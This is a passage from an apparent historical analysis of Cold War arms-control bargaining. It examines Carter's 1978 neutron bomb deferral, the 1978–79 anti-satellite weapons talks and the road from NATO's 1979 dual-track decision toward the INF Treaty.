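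By December 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to the former negotiator writing in The Christian Science Monitor. He found it instructive that missile defence, the exception to this pattern, had met extraordinarily strong opposition in Congress and among the public. The cruise missile faced no opposition that strong, and Kissinger, who had wanted it as leverage, had to argue with his own side about how much of it he could offer.

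## The neutron bomb: restraint without a return, 1977–1981

The neutron bomb, another new weapon of the late 1970s, had too few defenders, unlike the cruise missile, which had so many that Washington could not trade it away. President Carter hesitated over the neutron bomb for ten months, then in April 1978 put off producing it and said his final decision would depend on Soviet restraint. Critics of unreciprocated restraint often cite the episode because the Soviets gave almost nothing in return.

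### A small warhead for killing tank crews

The neutron bomb, officially called the enhanced-radiation warhead, is a very small hydrogen bomb designed to let the neutrons from its fusion reaction escape instead of absorbing them inside the weapon. Neutrons pass through armour and kill the people behind it. The table gives rough figures for an ordinary fission warhead and a strongly enhanced one.

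| Share of the energy released | Fission warhead | Enhanced-radiation warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | 50% | 30% |
| Heat | 35% | 20% |
| Immediate radiation | 5% | 45% |
| Lingering radiation | 10% | 5% |

By these shares, a one-kiloton neutron warhead (equal in energy to 1,000 tons of TNT) gives off as much immediate radiation as a nine-kiloton fission warhead. But its blast has only 0.3 kilotons of energy, against 4.5 for the fission warhead. Because the distance at which blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, the fission warhead would wreck an area about six times as large. This estimate ignores how air and armour absorb different kinds of radiation.

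The difference mattered to NATO planners because they expected to fight on West German soil. Past Daily's *Neutron Bomb, Aldo Moro, Fading Hopes* reproduces an April 1978 news report that put the Soviet advantage in tanks in central Europe at 3 to 1. NATO already had nuclear shells and short-range missiles to use against them, but these weapons would have destroyed many of the towns NATO was defending. The US Army wanted neutron warheads for its 8-inch guns and for Lance, a short-range missile. Tank crews near the explosion would collapse within minutes, but crews farther away might fight on for hours or days before they died.

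Supporters and critics drew opposite conclusions from the reduced damage. The Heritage Foundation's *Neutron Weapons and the Credibility of NATO Defense* (1978) argued that the weapon strengthened deterrence because Moscow would find it easier to believe that NATO would use it. Critics feared that NATO might use it and start a nuclear war that it could not keep small. In *Enhanced-Radiation Weapons* (Scientific American, 1978), Kaplan doubted the weapon's military usefulness and thought it could lead to an all-out nuclear exchange.

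### The uproar of 1977

On 6 June 1977 the Washington Post reported that the federal energy research budget contained money for a "neutron killer warhead". President Ford had approved the program, and the United States had presented it to NATO in 1976 as part of modernising the Lance missile. But according to Viola's (2015) dissertation, *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, which is based on records in the Carter Library, Carter learned of it from the newspaper in his fifth month in office. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, later admitted that the administration was "quite unprepared for the political storm that hit".

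Senator Mark Hatfield led the opposition to the weapon in Congress (Aquino 2002). Congress still approved the money and left the decision on production to Carter. Carter leaned towards going ahead at first, and in July he wrote to the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee that the weapon would add to deterrence and that he wanted to keep the option. But he also feared that any battlefield use of nuclear weapons would escalate, and Viola thinks this fear gradually convinced him that the warhead had little military value.

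In West Germany the dispute divided the governing Social Democratic Party. Egon Bahr, the party's executive secretary, attacked the weapon on moral grounds, while Chancellor Helmut Schmidt wanted to keep the question inside the government. *Germany and the politics of the neutron bomb, 1975-1979* describes how their argument made a secret matter public. In the Netherlands, communists helped to organise protests, and some members of the centre-right coalition also dissented.

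The Soviet government ran a large propaganda campaign against the neutron bomb. InsideHook's *Inside a '$100 Million' Russian Propaganda Operation, 40 Years Ago* gives a figure for its cost, but it is hard to see how anyone outside Moscow could have checked it. The campaign probably made the protests bigger, but many Europeans had their own reason to object, because NATO would have exploded these warheads in their countries.

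### A plan to trade it

Carter did not want to produce a weapon that the allies would refuse to accept, so he asked them to commit to deployment first. Allied leaders preferred to let Washington decide and then go along with it. Richard Burt, who covered defence for The New York Times, gave roughly this explanation on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*. Each side wanted the other to take the political blame.

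By early 1978 officials had worked out a compromise. The United States would announce that it was producing the warhead, then offer not to deploy it if the Soviets gave up the SS-20, a new mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the United States. If there was no agreement after about two years, NATO would deploy the warhead. This dual-track approach dealt with the credibility problem by fixing in advance what would happen if the talks failed.

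The compromise depended on several governments. West Germany did not want to be the only country on the continent to take the warheads, and by mid-March the Dutch parliament had voted against having them in the Netherlands, as The Press' *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978) reported. NATO's council was due to discuss the plan on 20 March, but Carter called the meeting off.

On 31 March Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told Schmidt in Hamburg that Carter would probably decide against production. Christopher reported the meeting in the State Department's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom to the Department*. Schmidt, who could not hide his astonishment, said that West Germany had agreed to the whole plan before 20 March, including deployment on its own territory. He had welcomed the idea of using the weapon as a bargaining chip against the SS-20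 or, preferably, Soviet tanks. When Christopher asked whether a decision against production might still influence Soviet behaviour in a general way, Schmidt replied, "what did you get out of the B–1 decision?"

Schmidt's preference for trading the warhead for Soviet tanks made sense, since NATO wanted the warhead to stop them. But the Western allies were already offering to withdraw 1,000 older US nuclear warheads and 29,000 US troops if the Soviets took 68,000 troops and 1,700 tanks out of central Europe. The talks over that exchange had gone on since 1973 without result, so there was no strong reason to expect that a few hundred new warheads would persuade the Soviets to withdraw their tanks.

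### What Moscow was offering

In a letter dated 5 January 1978, Brezhnev proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries all renounce the production of neutron weapons, and said he was ready to start negotiations at any moment. Otherwise, he warned, the Soviet Union would have to meet the challenge as it had when the atomic bomb appeared. The State Department passed the letter on to NATO in *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1978). The first English text, which the Soviets supplied, contained a promise to "respond in kind", but American officials then found that the phrase was not in the Russian.

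The terms were equal on paper but favored Moscow. NATO wanted neutron warheads because it had fewer tanks than the Warsaw Pact. A mutual ban would have deprived NATO of a weapon it might need, while the Soviets, with more tanks, could easily do without it. The Soviet proposal on MIRVs in 1970 had also been lopsided, although in that case Moscow was trying to keep the right to catch up.

Judging from *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, which Ambassador Dobrynin delivered on 28 February, Carter's reply discussed the weapon's military characteristics. Brezhnev complained that he had expected something more constructive. He repeated the offer of a mutual ban and asked Washington to consider it "without attempts to link it with other questions". That ruled out the SS-20 exchange before the Americans had proposed it, and Washington apparently never formally offered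 it to Moscow.

On 7 April, Carter (1978) announced in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President* that he was deferring production of the neutron bomb. He said his later decision would depend partly on whether Moscow showed restraint in building and deploying nuclear and conventional forces that threatened the United States and Western Europe. He also ordered the modernisation of the Lance missile and the 8-inch shell to continue, leaving room to add the neutron components.

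This was much vaguer than the three-step plan. Carter named no Soviet weapon, number or date, so Moscow could not have known how much restraint would be enough. By May, Washington wanted reductions in Warsaw Pact forces in central Europe, according to *Brezhnev calls for cuts, but Bonn firm on N-bomb*, a Reuter report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Within a few months, Washington had gone from asking for a concession on the SS-20 to asking for general restraint, and then for troop cuts.

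Tass, the Soviet state news agency, reacted first, saying Carter was only trying to create a climate in which Europeans would accept the weapon later, as The Press' *Moscow* (1978) reported. Later in April Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would not produce neutron weapons as long as the United States didn't. This was roughly what he had offered in January, but without a treaty. During his visit to West Germany in May, he refused to cut Warsaw Pact forces in exchange for the neutron bomb. That June the Soviet side in the troop talks accepted equal ceilings in principle, but it claimed that its forces were already about the same size as NATO's, so this possible return for Carter's restraint would have removed few soldiers.

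The SS-20 deployments continued. In October 1978 the United States announced it would start producing components for neutron warheads, and the Soviet government newspaper Izvestia accused Carter of introducing the weapon piecemeal to avoid alarming the public (*Crucial time for S.A.L.T. in Moscow*, Papers Past). The next month Brezhnev told visiting US senators that the Soviet Union had already tested a neutron weapon.

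In August 1981, President Reagan decided to produce the complete warheads but keep them in storage (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The Neutron Bomb*). They stayed in the United States. Reagan had said in 1978 that the weapon "could be the ideal deterrent" (Biddle 1981, *Neutron Bomb*). In September 1981, Carter cited Soviet aggression and said he did not disagree with Reagan's decision (UPI, reposted in *Carter shelves production of neutron bombs, amid pressure from allies*).

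### Did giving it up first buy nothing?

The usual lesson is that Carter gave up a bargaining chip before negotiating and so got nothing for it. Gerald Ford had warned that even a delay would be "a very serious mistake", a remark that Papers Past's *Peking* quotes from China's news agency. The Soviet record after April 1978 fits this view. In October 1979, when NATO was about to approve new missiles in Europe, Brezhnev announced that he would withdraw 20,000 troops and 1,000 tanks from East Germany to try to stop the deployment. He had made no such gesture after Carter's deferral.

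Carter gave up less than people remember, which complicates the lesson. He kept the option open and had the components built. Viola found that in August 1978 Carter wrote to Brzezinski that he would produce and deploy the weapon if the Europeans committed to accepting it. In March 1980 Carter told Franz Josef Strauss, the leader of Bavaria, that the United States was "still building the neutron bomb". Viola concludes that Carter quietly began production years before Reagan. "Quietly" is an overstatement, since Washington had announced the component work and Izvestia had attacked it within days. Moscow therefore had reason to think the weapon might return, but it made no further concessions.

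Stopping the weapon may also never have mattered much to Moscow. NATO already had about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe, and the new ones would have replaced some of these without adding a new kind of threat. Brezhnev's complaints suggest otherwise. In a January 1978 letter he attached the most serious importance to the question, and in February he publicly listed the neutron bomb among the obstacles to better relations. But he could complain without giving anything up. He rejected any link with other weapons in February, five weeks before the deferral, when production was still a real possibility. This is the best evidence that holding on to the weapon a little longer would not have persuaded Moscow to trade away the SS-20.

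Moscow could also try to stop the weapon without making concessions, by encouraging opposition in Western Europe and waiting. In the trade model, a rival concedes less when it doubts that the program will survive, and here the Soviets could reduce its chances themselves. Soviet leaders had watched the Senate debate Safeguard from outside, but in 1977 they could appeal directly to voters in the countries that would have to host the warheads.

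Allied politics may have ended the chance of a trade before Carter did. *Prelude to the Euromissile Crisis*, a Wilson Center working paper on the Dutch case, finds that Dutch reluctance helped weaken the NATO compromise but that widespread public aversion to the weapon was more decisive. Christopher told Schmidt that the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and, to Schmidt's surprise, Belgium had reservations about production.

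Bonn, however, was still willing. Schmidt's private account to Christopher matches what he told parliament two weeks later, that West Germany had said six months earlier that it was ready to take the weapons (The Press' *Support for Carter* (1978)). He had some reason to exaggerate in public, because by then he would not have to keep the promise. But he had also just won a parliamentary vote on the subject by 15 votes, more than his usual majority, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on his telephone call to Carter. The resolution endorsed the deferral as well as his own policy, so the result doesn't prove that he could have won a vote on deployment.

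Viola thinks Carter deferred the weapon because he did not believe in it, not because of European resistance. This is hard to reconcile with Carter's note of August 1978, in which he made European acceptance his only condition. Both explanations are probably partly true. Carter might have produced the weapon despite Dutch opposition if he had believed in it, or despite his own doubts if his allies had been firmer.

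The affair is therefore weak evidence for a general rule about giving up weapons first, because Washington never made the offer that would have shown whether Moscow would make a concession in return. Carter's timing still did damage, because he cancelled the plan just when his most important ally had accepted it. The vague condition he put in its place was less useful than a definite offer, even one that Moscow would have refused.

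Restraint without a prior agreement has sometimes brought a return. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, which by then included the neutron warheads. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. He had his own reasons to want them, since the Soviet Union was breaking up and its short-range warheads were spread across several republics. Brezhnev had no comparable reason to reduce his forces in 1978.

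### What NATO did differently

By July 1978, when Carter met Schmidt in Bonn, the two governments were discussing "gray area" systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* on the meeting. These weapons, such as the SS-20, could hit Europe but fell outside SALT. The Carter administration now had to show the allies that it would see a decision through, and Schmidt needed to be sure that West Germany would not stand alone.

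The next plan kept the three steps but changed the parts that had failed. Washington took responsibility for producing the new missiles, several European countries agreed to host them together, and NATO attached a specific offer to negotiate when it approved the missiles in December 1979. Protests continued, and the Wilson Center paper calls the neutron bomb affair the opening act of the much larger movement against the new missiles. Soviet leaders had watched Carter retreat in 1978 and had some reason to expect that NATO would back down too.

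## Anti-satellite weapons and the talks of 1978–79

In March 1978, as the plan to trade the neutron bomb was failing, the Carter administration was preparing to bargain with Moscow over anti-satellite weapons. Carter took the dual-track approach again, but this time the United States was behind. The Soviet Union had an interceptor that could attack satellites in low orbits, and the United States had only a development program.

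### Two ways to destroy a satellite

The Soviet interceptor was a small satellite. A rocket put it into orbit, where it chased its target for one or two revolutions of about an hour and a half each, then exploded nearby and sprayed the target with metal fragments. The rocket had to launch when the Earth's rotation carried the launch site under the target's orbit, which happens about twice a day, so the Soviets might have to wait up to 12 hours to attack a particular satellite. The target's owner could also watch the chase and perhaps move the satellite out of the way.

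The American weapon was a missile fired from an F-15 in a steep climb. It released a small heat-seeking vehicle that flew straight at the satellite without entering orbit and hit it at about seven kilometres per second. At that speed each kilogram carries roughly six times the energy of a kilogram of TNT, so the vehicle needed no explosive. The attack took minutes, and the aircraft could fly to a place the satellite would pass over.

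Neither weapon could reach the orbits 36,000 kilometres up, where the United States kept its early-warning satellites. But many other satellites flew within range, including the Soviet ones that tracked American ships.

The United States had once been ahead in anti-satellite weapons. *ASAT Arms Control* (1985), a chapter of a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that the Army and then the Air Force kept nuclear-armed interceptors on Pacific islands from 1963, and that the Air Force formally retired the last in 1975. The Soviets tested their interceptor from 1968 to 1971 and started again in 1976. Many of the later tests failed, but CIA director Stansfield Turner said in 1978 that the "Russians can kill us in space" (quoted in Bateman 2020, *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*).

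### Ford's order and Carter's offer

In a National Security Council memo, Smith (1976; not the SALT negotiator) summarised a panel's view of whether the United States could rely on diplomacy instead of an anti-satellite weapon. The panel thought this was "not a realistic option", partly because nobody could verify a ban on possessing such weapons. It also thought that a Soviet decision to attack American satellites would not depend on whether the United States could attack Soviet ones. If so, an American weapon would do little to protect American satellites, and the case for it depended on its ability to destroy Soviet satellites.

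President Ford accepted that case in his last week in office. His order, published in the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 345*, cited Soviet satellites that found ships and passed their positions to anti-ship missiles. He wanted a non-nuclear interceptor that could disable six to ten important satellites within a week, and electronic means of interfering with them. Ford did not intend the weapon as a bargaining chip. He asked for ideas on arms control, but only ones that would complement the weapon, such as limits on interceptors for high orbits, and under the order this work "should not delay" the program.

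Carter was more interested in a trade. In March 1977 he announced that he had suggested to the Soviets that both countries give up the ability to destroy observation satellites. According to *ASAT Arms Control*, the Pentagon announced that month that it was accelerating its military space programs.

The following winter Carter's senior advisers agreed on the outline of a treaty, recorded in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. The treaty would ban the use of anti-satellite weapons and most tests of them in space, but both sides could still test weapons on the ground and test electronic means of interfering with satellites even in space. The advisers also wanted to propose that both sides stop testing in space immediately, as a sign of good faith. A short pause would not have held back the United States, because only the Soviets had anything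 to test. A permanent ban, however, would have left the Soviets with the only tested interceptor, so the advisers ordered a study of whether to accept the Soviet lead or let both sides test until they were more even.

Carter had so far forbidden the Pentagon to plan tests in space. Brzezinski wanted to lift the restriction before Secretary of State Cyrus Vance first raised the subject with the Soviets, "to assure that they have this message", according to a note in the State Department's *Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Weapons and Talks*. Defense Secretary Brown agreed because the weapon needed tests against real targets. Vance wanted the new order to state that Carter must approve any test.

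Brzezinski, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, told Carter that lifting the restriction would make the Soviets more likely to accept American proposals by showing that the United States was serious about the weapon. He suggested handling Vance's condition as a private understanding between Carter and Brown, so that it would not weaken the statement. Carter agreed and lifted the restriction on 10 March 1978. In the trade model's terms, he was trying to raise Moscow's estimate of q, the chance that the program would go ahead, while keeping the power to stop it.

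In May 1978 President Carter issued a national space policy, *Presidential Directive/NSC–37*, which the State Department has published. It told the Pentagon to "vigorously pursue" an anti-satellite weapon but not to produce any part of it that a treaty with the Soviets covered. Some research would continue in case Moscow broke the treaty. The White House published the main points in June. The government had therefore decided in advance what it would give up, which it had never managed to do with the cruise missile.

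### The three rounds

The American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki from 8 to 16 June 1978, in Bern from 23 January to 16 February 1979, and in Vienna from 23 April to 15 June 1979. Robert Buchheim led the Americans for most of the talks. The Soviets had stopped testing their interceptor on 19 May 1978, three weeks before the first round. The Washington Post reported in 1979 that American officials admitted they didn't know why.

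Carter's policy called for a ban on anti-satellite capabilities, which would have meant dismantling the Soviet interceptor. But the outline his advisers had agreed on did not require that, and neither did the terms in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* in March 1979. Vance wanted an initial agreement to protect satellites from attack, together with a one-year test ban. The Soviets may well have been unwilling to scrap a working system, but Washington was not making that a condition in the spring of 1979.

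The difficulty of verification was a good reason to leave dismantling for later. A few hidden missiles make little difference to a force of 1,000, but a few hidden interceptors could destroy most of a country's important low satellites. Weapons built for other purposes can also destroy satellites. The United States has no dedicated anti-satellite missile today, but the Secure World Foundation's *U.S. Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024) notes that the country has used a missile-defence interceptor against a satellite in a very low orbit.

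The main dispute in Vienna was over what the Soviets called "hostile acts". They wanted an exception that would let a country attack a satellite that was being used against it. Buchheim (1979), in *Telegram From the Embassy in Austria*, reported a long argument on 4 May with the chief Soviet negotiator, Khlestov, who said that a country might have to act against such a satellite within minutes or hours, while withdrawing from the treaty would take weeks or months. Buchheim found it hard to take seriously the idea that a satellite might suddenly become a monster that could devour Cleveland in one bite. He replied that countries could defend themselves without damaging, destroying or moving a satellite, though he would not say how.

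The strongest objection came from another American delegate, Bradburn, who argued that the exception would let each side do whatever it could have done without an agreement. On 17 May Vance told Ambassador Dobrynin that the exception would make the agreement "hollow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*. Vance offered to reaffirm the UN Charter's right of self-defence and to arrange prompt consultations.

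The American position was somewhat inconsistent. Ford had ordered the weapon so that the United States could attack satellites that helped the Soviets sink ships, but Moscow could easily have defended its use of those satellites as legitimate, just as Washington would have defended its own. Each side wanted its satellites to be safe in peacetime and the other's to be vulnerable in war.

Two related disputes looked easier to settle. The Soviets worried that the United States might claim protection for a nominally American satellite that China was really using. Vance proposed to protect any satellite either side launched, as long as that side continued to share in its use. The Soviets also considered some satellites illegal, such as those that broadcast television directly into other countries. Vance thought the reference to self-defence might satisfy them without conceding that the United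 States had any illegal satellites.

The Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, was another problem. It was designed to retrieve satellites, and Moscow insisted that any agreement cover it. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* notes that the Soviets were then secretly developing their own shuttle. The Soviets also proposed a ban on moving a satellite out of its orbit, probably with the American shuttle in mind. Buchheim's side accepted that ban but could not have agreed to treat the whole shuttle as a weapon.

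By mid-May the delegations had begun a joint draft. Vance welcomed the Soviet reply on the test suspension and hoped to finish in time for the summit where Carter and Brezhnev would sign SALT II. The delegations ran out of time and ended the round three days before the signing. They agreed that whichever side was ready to resume would notify the other, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, neither did.

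*ASAT Arms Control* calls the different status of the two programs a substantial impediment to progress. That is a fair explanation of why Washington wanted only a temporary test ban. It is less convincing on why the two sides didn't agree even on that, because in the last weeks they were getting closer on tests but remained far apart on hostile acts.

In March 1980 the Pentagon secretly told the armed services committees that Carter had approved tests in space. On 18 April the Soviets resumed their own tests after a pause of nearly two years. News of Carter's approval had leaked quickly, but the talks had also lapsed by then, so it isn't clear why the Soviets resumed when they did.

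### Soviet offers and congressional limits

President Reagan kept the program and stopped seeking a treaty. Defence guidance from 1982, parts of which reached the press, called for an operational weapon by 1987 and for avoiding any agreement that would prevent it.

Moscow now became the side asking for limits. In August 1981 it sent the United Nations a draft treaty that would have banned weapons stationed in orbit but let both countries keep their existing anti-satellite programs. In August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, and he told visiting US senators that he was ready to eliminate existing systems and ban new ones. A second draft treaty followed within days. Until then Moscow had maintained that its space program was purely peaceful.

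The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. In a report to Congress in March 1984, it said that verification was too difficult and that the United States needed to be able to threaten Soviet targeting satellites. The second draft also banned military use of manned spacecraft, which was unacceptable to the United States because the Shuttle launched its military satellites. Hackett of the Heritage Foundation argued in *Violating SALT* that a test ban would lock the United States into inferiority. That had been a good argument against a permanent ban in 1978, but it was weaker once Moscow had offered to destroy its own system.

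Congress was more interested. It never cancelled the weapon, but it put conditions on testing it against objects in space:

| Fiscal year | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1984 | The president certifies that he is trying in good faith to negotiate a ban and that tests are necessary |
| 1985 | A similar certification, no tests before March 1985, and no more than three that year |
| 1986–88 | No tests unless the Soviets test first |

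On 13 September 1985 an F-15 missile destroyed Solwind, an ageing American satellite that was still returning data about the Sun. It was the weapon's only test against a satellite. Ford's experts had wanted a limited capability by 1980. Moscow had warned that such a test would free it from its promise, but it did not resume testing. In December Congress adopted the stricter rule, and the Air Force had to aim its two remaining test flights at stars.

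The Air Force could no longer show that the missile worked reliably, and the program's cost was rising. The Air Force had projected that the system would cost $3.6 billion, but the General Accounting Office, which audits spending for Congress, reportedly warned that it could cost $15 billion or more. The Reagan administration cancelled the program in 1988 for budgetary, technical and political reasons, according to the Secure World Foundation. The Air Force had planned to deploy 112 missiles. The manufacturer had built 15, and test flights had used five of them.

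### Why there was no trade

The United States was behind and wanted to catch up before it accepted permanent limits, as Moscow had with MIRV. It also wanted to keep its program because a treaty could remove the Soviet interceptor but leave the Soviet satellites that tracked American ships. Those satellites were the American weapon's main target, and Moscow was not offering to give them up, so in the trade model V was high for the Pentagon from the start.

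Andropov's offer suggests that Moscow took the American program seriously. It came a few months before the F-15 missile's first flight test, when the Soviets could see that the Americans were likely to end up with the better weapon. It also came five months after Reagan announced his plan for missile defences, including space-based ones that the Soviet draft would have prohibited. *ASAT Arms Control* reports that American experts disagreed about whether Moscow wanted an agreement or only propaganda. The question was never settled, because Washington made no counter-offer. A counter-offer could have dropped the clause on manned spacecraft and asked for inspection of the Soviet launch sites. A Soviet refusal would have exposed the original offer as propaganda, and acceptance would have helped solve the verification problem.

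Congress banned anti-satellite tests only for as long as the Soviets also refrained from testing. The Soviets had not tested since June 1982 and were already promising to hold back, so the United States lost its weapon in exchange for the continuation of an existing pause. It had earlier turned down a chance to negotiate the destruction of the Soviet interceptor, which remained in service after the F-15 program ended.

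## Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles, 1979–1987

The anti-satellite talks ended in June 1979 without a signed agreement. That December NATO tried the dual-track approach again, with new American missiles for Europe, and this time the allies carried out both parts. They began deploying the missiles in 1983 while still offering to limit them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy them, along with the Soviet missiles that had alarmed the allies. Woolf notes that analysts often treat the case as a near-perfect example of leverage, though she doesn't agree.

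### The SS-20 and the gap in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres. It replaced two older missiles that carried one warhead each. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the SS-20 carried three warheads, was more accurate, and could be moved and hidden. Alaska was the only part of the United States within its range.

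Cooper describes the problem this created for NATO. The Warsaw Pact had larger conventional forces, so NATO threatened to use short-range nuclear weapons if it was losing a war. Those weapons could not reach Soviet territory, but the Soviets could respond by firing SS-20s at targets all over Western Europe. The United States would then have to either hold back or fire its long-range missiles at the Soviet Union, which would lead to Soviet missile strikes on American cities. Allied governments, above all West Germany's, were not sure a president would fire. Strategists called this danger decoupling, because it would separate the defence of Europe from that of the United States.

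NATO had aircraft that could reach the Soviet Union, but they were ageing and vulnerable, and it had no land-based missiles with enough range.

Soviet leaders don't seem to have planned the SS-20 as a way to split NATO. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* (Savranskaya and Blanton) quotes Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department. He said that the defence minister and a few party secretaries made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from the missile designers and factories. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr, 2009) cites a general who boasted that the missile could "hold all of Europe hostage" but admitted that Moscow had not foreseen some of the consequences. The SS-20 therefore had the kind of industrial support that makes a weapon hard to trade, but Moscow later gave it up.

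### The decision of December 1979

On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers approved a plan to deploy 572 single-warhead American missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (NATO, 1979). In the same statement they promised to withdraw 1,000 older American warheads, so the total in Europe would fall, and backed an American offer to negotiate limits on missiles of this kind. The new missiles would not arrive until late 1983, which left nearly four years for talks.

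Pershing II could reach targets about 1,800 kilometres away in around ten minutes, so it could attack those that might soon move or fire. The ground-launched cruise missile, a land-based version of the weapon Kissinger had once wanted as leverage, took hours to arrive but could fly about 2,500 kilometres and attack a wider variety of targets.

NATO's planners wanted more than a token force, but they did not try to match the Soviets, whom they expected to have about 3,900 warheads in this class by the mid-1980s. Raymond Garthoff, a former SALT delegate cited by Burr, explained that an equal force in Europe might have implied that NATO could fight a nuclear war there without American long-range weapons, which was what the allies feared.

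The missiles would have had a military purpose even if Moscow had limited the SS-20. Woolf points out that the allies worried about the short range of NATO's nuclear weapons and the Soviet ability to strike the United States, and limiting the SS-20 would have changed neither. The 1979 statement partly supports her, since it called the deployment necessary for NATO's deterrence and defence. But its last sentence left NATO a way to stop by promising to re-examine its needs in the light of what the negotiations achieved. A Dutch delegate had already raised the possibility of a deal good enough for NATO to suspend its plans.

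NATO allies disagreed about both the missiles and the talks. In 1978 British diplomats had worried that arms control would give governments an excuse not to deploy. The Dutch proposed that NATO approve production and decide about deployment later. David Aaron, the White House representative, replied that he could not ask Congress to pay for missiles that no ally had agreed to host. West Germany refused to be the only host on the continent, as it had with the neutron bomb, so the plan spread the missiles over West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. Even then, Belgium gave itself six months before it would accept any, and the Netherlands put off its decision for two years.

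### The zero option and the walk in the woods

Brezhnev had tried to prevent the decision in October 1979 by offering to reduce the medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed none. After NATO made the decision, Moscow refused to talk unless NATO reversed it. Moscow dropped that condition in July 1980, and preliminary talks began in Geneva that autumn. Carter's negotiators wanted equal limits, but the Soviets proposed a freeze that would have let them keep every SS-20 already in place while the United States deployed nothing.

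On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel the American deployment if the Soviets dismantled all their SS-20s and the older missiles the SS-20 was replacing. This became known as the zero option. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had argued for it at a National Security Council meeting five weeks earlier. *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, another chapter of the Nitze biography, quotes him as saying there that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it and the Americans would look like "the White Hats". Some former officials whom Cooper interviewed believe that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the worldwide ban, also meant it to fail.

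Reagan himself seems to have been sincere. In January 1982 he wrote in his diary that he had told his negotiators even one nuclear missile in Europe was too many. But Ambassador Dobrynin understandably could not believe the offer was serious. Washington wanted Moscow to destroy hundreds of missiles it had already deployed, in return for a promise about missiles that were not yet ready. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compares this to offering "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds".

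Formal talks opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981, with Paul Nitze leading the Americans and Yuli Kvitsinsky the Soviets. The Soviets wanted to keep all the new American missiles out of Europe. They proposed limiting each side to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft, with British and French nuclear forces counted in the Western total. Washington refused to bargain over its allies' weapons. It also insisted on worldwide limits, because the Soviets could otherwise have moved their SS-20s to Asia. According to two of Cooper's interviewees, Japan objected to such a move.

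On 16 July 1982 Nitze and Kvitsinsky privately worked out a compromise near Geneva, on what became known as the walk in the woods. By the usual accounts, each side would have had 75 launchers in Europe. The American launchers would have held four cruise missiles each, for 300 warheads, and the 75 SS-20s would have carried 225. The Soviets would have frozen their SS-20s in Asia, and the United States would have given up Pershing II.

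Nitze had gone beyond his instructions. Pentagon officials opposed giving up the fast Pershing II while the Soviets kept some of their own fast missiles, and both governments rejected the formula that September. Moscow had less reason than Washington to refuse, since the deal would have removed the weapon it feared most. But it still had a chance of keeping all the American missiles out of Western Europe without giving anything up.

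### Protest, deployment and the walkout

The Soviet Union was counting on political opposition in Western Europe to stop the deployment. Each host country would hold an election before its missiles arrived, and opposition was strong. About 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981, and around half a million in The Hague two years later. The Soviets encouraged the protests with a publicity campaign, as they had over the neutron bomb. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that Brezhnev never believed NATO would deploy, which was a reasonable guess after Carter deferred production of the neutron bomb in 1978.

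The protests damaged Schmidt politically, though he had done more than any other European leader to bring about the NATO decision. The missiles divided his party, and he lost office in October 1982 when his coalition broke up, though the partners had also quarrelled over the economy. But his successor, Helmut Kohl, supported the deployment and won the March 1983 election. Margaret Thatcher, who also supported it, won in Britain that June.

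As the date approached, Moscow raised its offer. Nitze had asked Kvitsinsky whether a deal could leave the United States with 100 missiles, and Kvitsinsky told him it was "572 or nothing". In mid-November 1983, Kvitsinsky asked for an urgent meeting. According to Time's *A Soviet Walkout*, he told Nitze that if Washington proposed it, Moscow would accept a cut of 572 on its own side in return for no American missiles, and would set aside the British and French forces for the time being.

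This was Moscow's best offer so far, and it came before any Pershing II was ready to fire. But it would have left the Soviets with some missiles in this class and the United States with none, and Washington wanted equal rights. On 22 November the West German parliament voted for deployment. The Soviets walked out of the talks the next day.

### Gorbachev's offers and the treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union held no talks on these missiles in 1984. Deployment continued in West Germany, Britain and Italy while Belgium prepared its base. In January 1985 Secretary of State George Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to resume talks, with parallel negotiations on intermediate-range missiles, strategic arms and space weapons. The talks opened in March, the same week Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

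The table follows Moscow's offers, using the State Department's dates from 1985 onwards.

| Date | American missiles in Europe | What Moscow would do |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | None | Reduce missiles in the western Soviet Union |
| 1981–82 | None | Accept 300 missiles and aircraft each, counting British and French forces |
| November 1983 | None | Cut by 572 |
| Autumn 1985 | Some cruise missiles | Keep as many SS-20 warheads as the Americans, British and French had together |
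| January 1986 | None | Remove all its own from Europe |
| October 1986 | None | The same, and keep 100 warheads elsewhere, as would the United States |
| July 1987 | None | Destroy all of them worldwide, and shorter-range missiles too |

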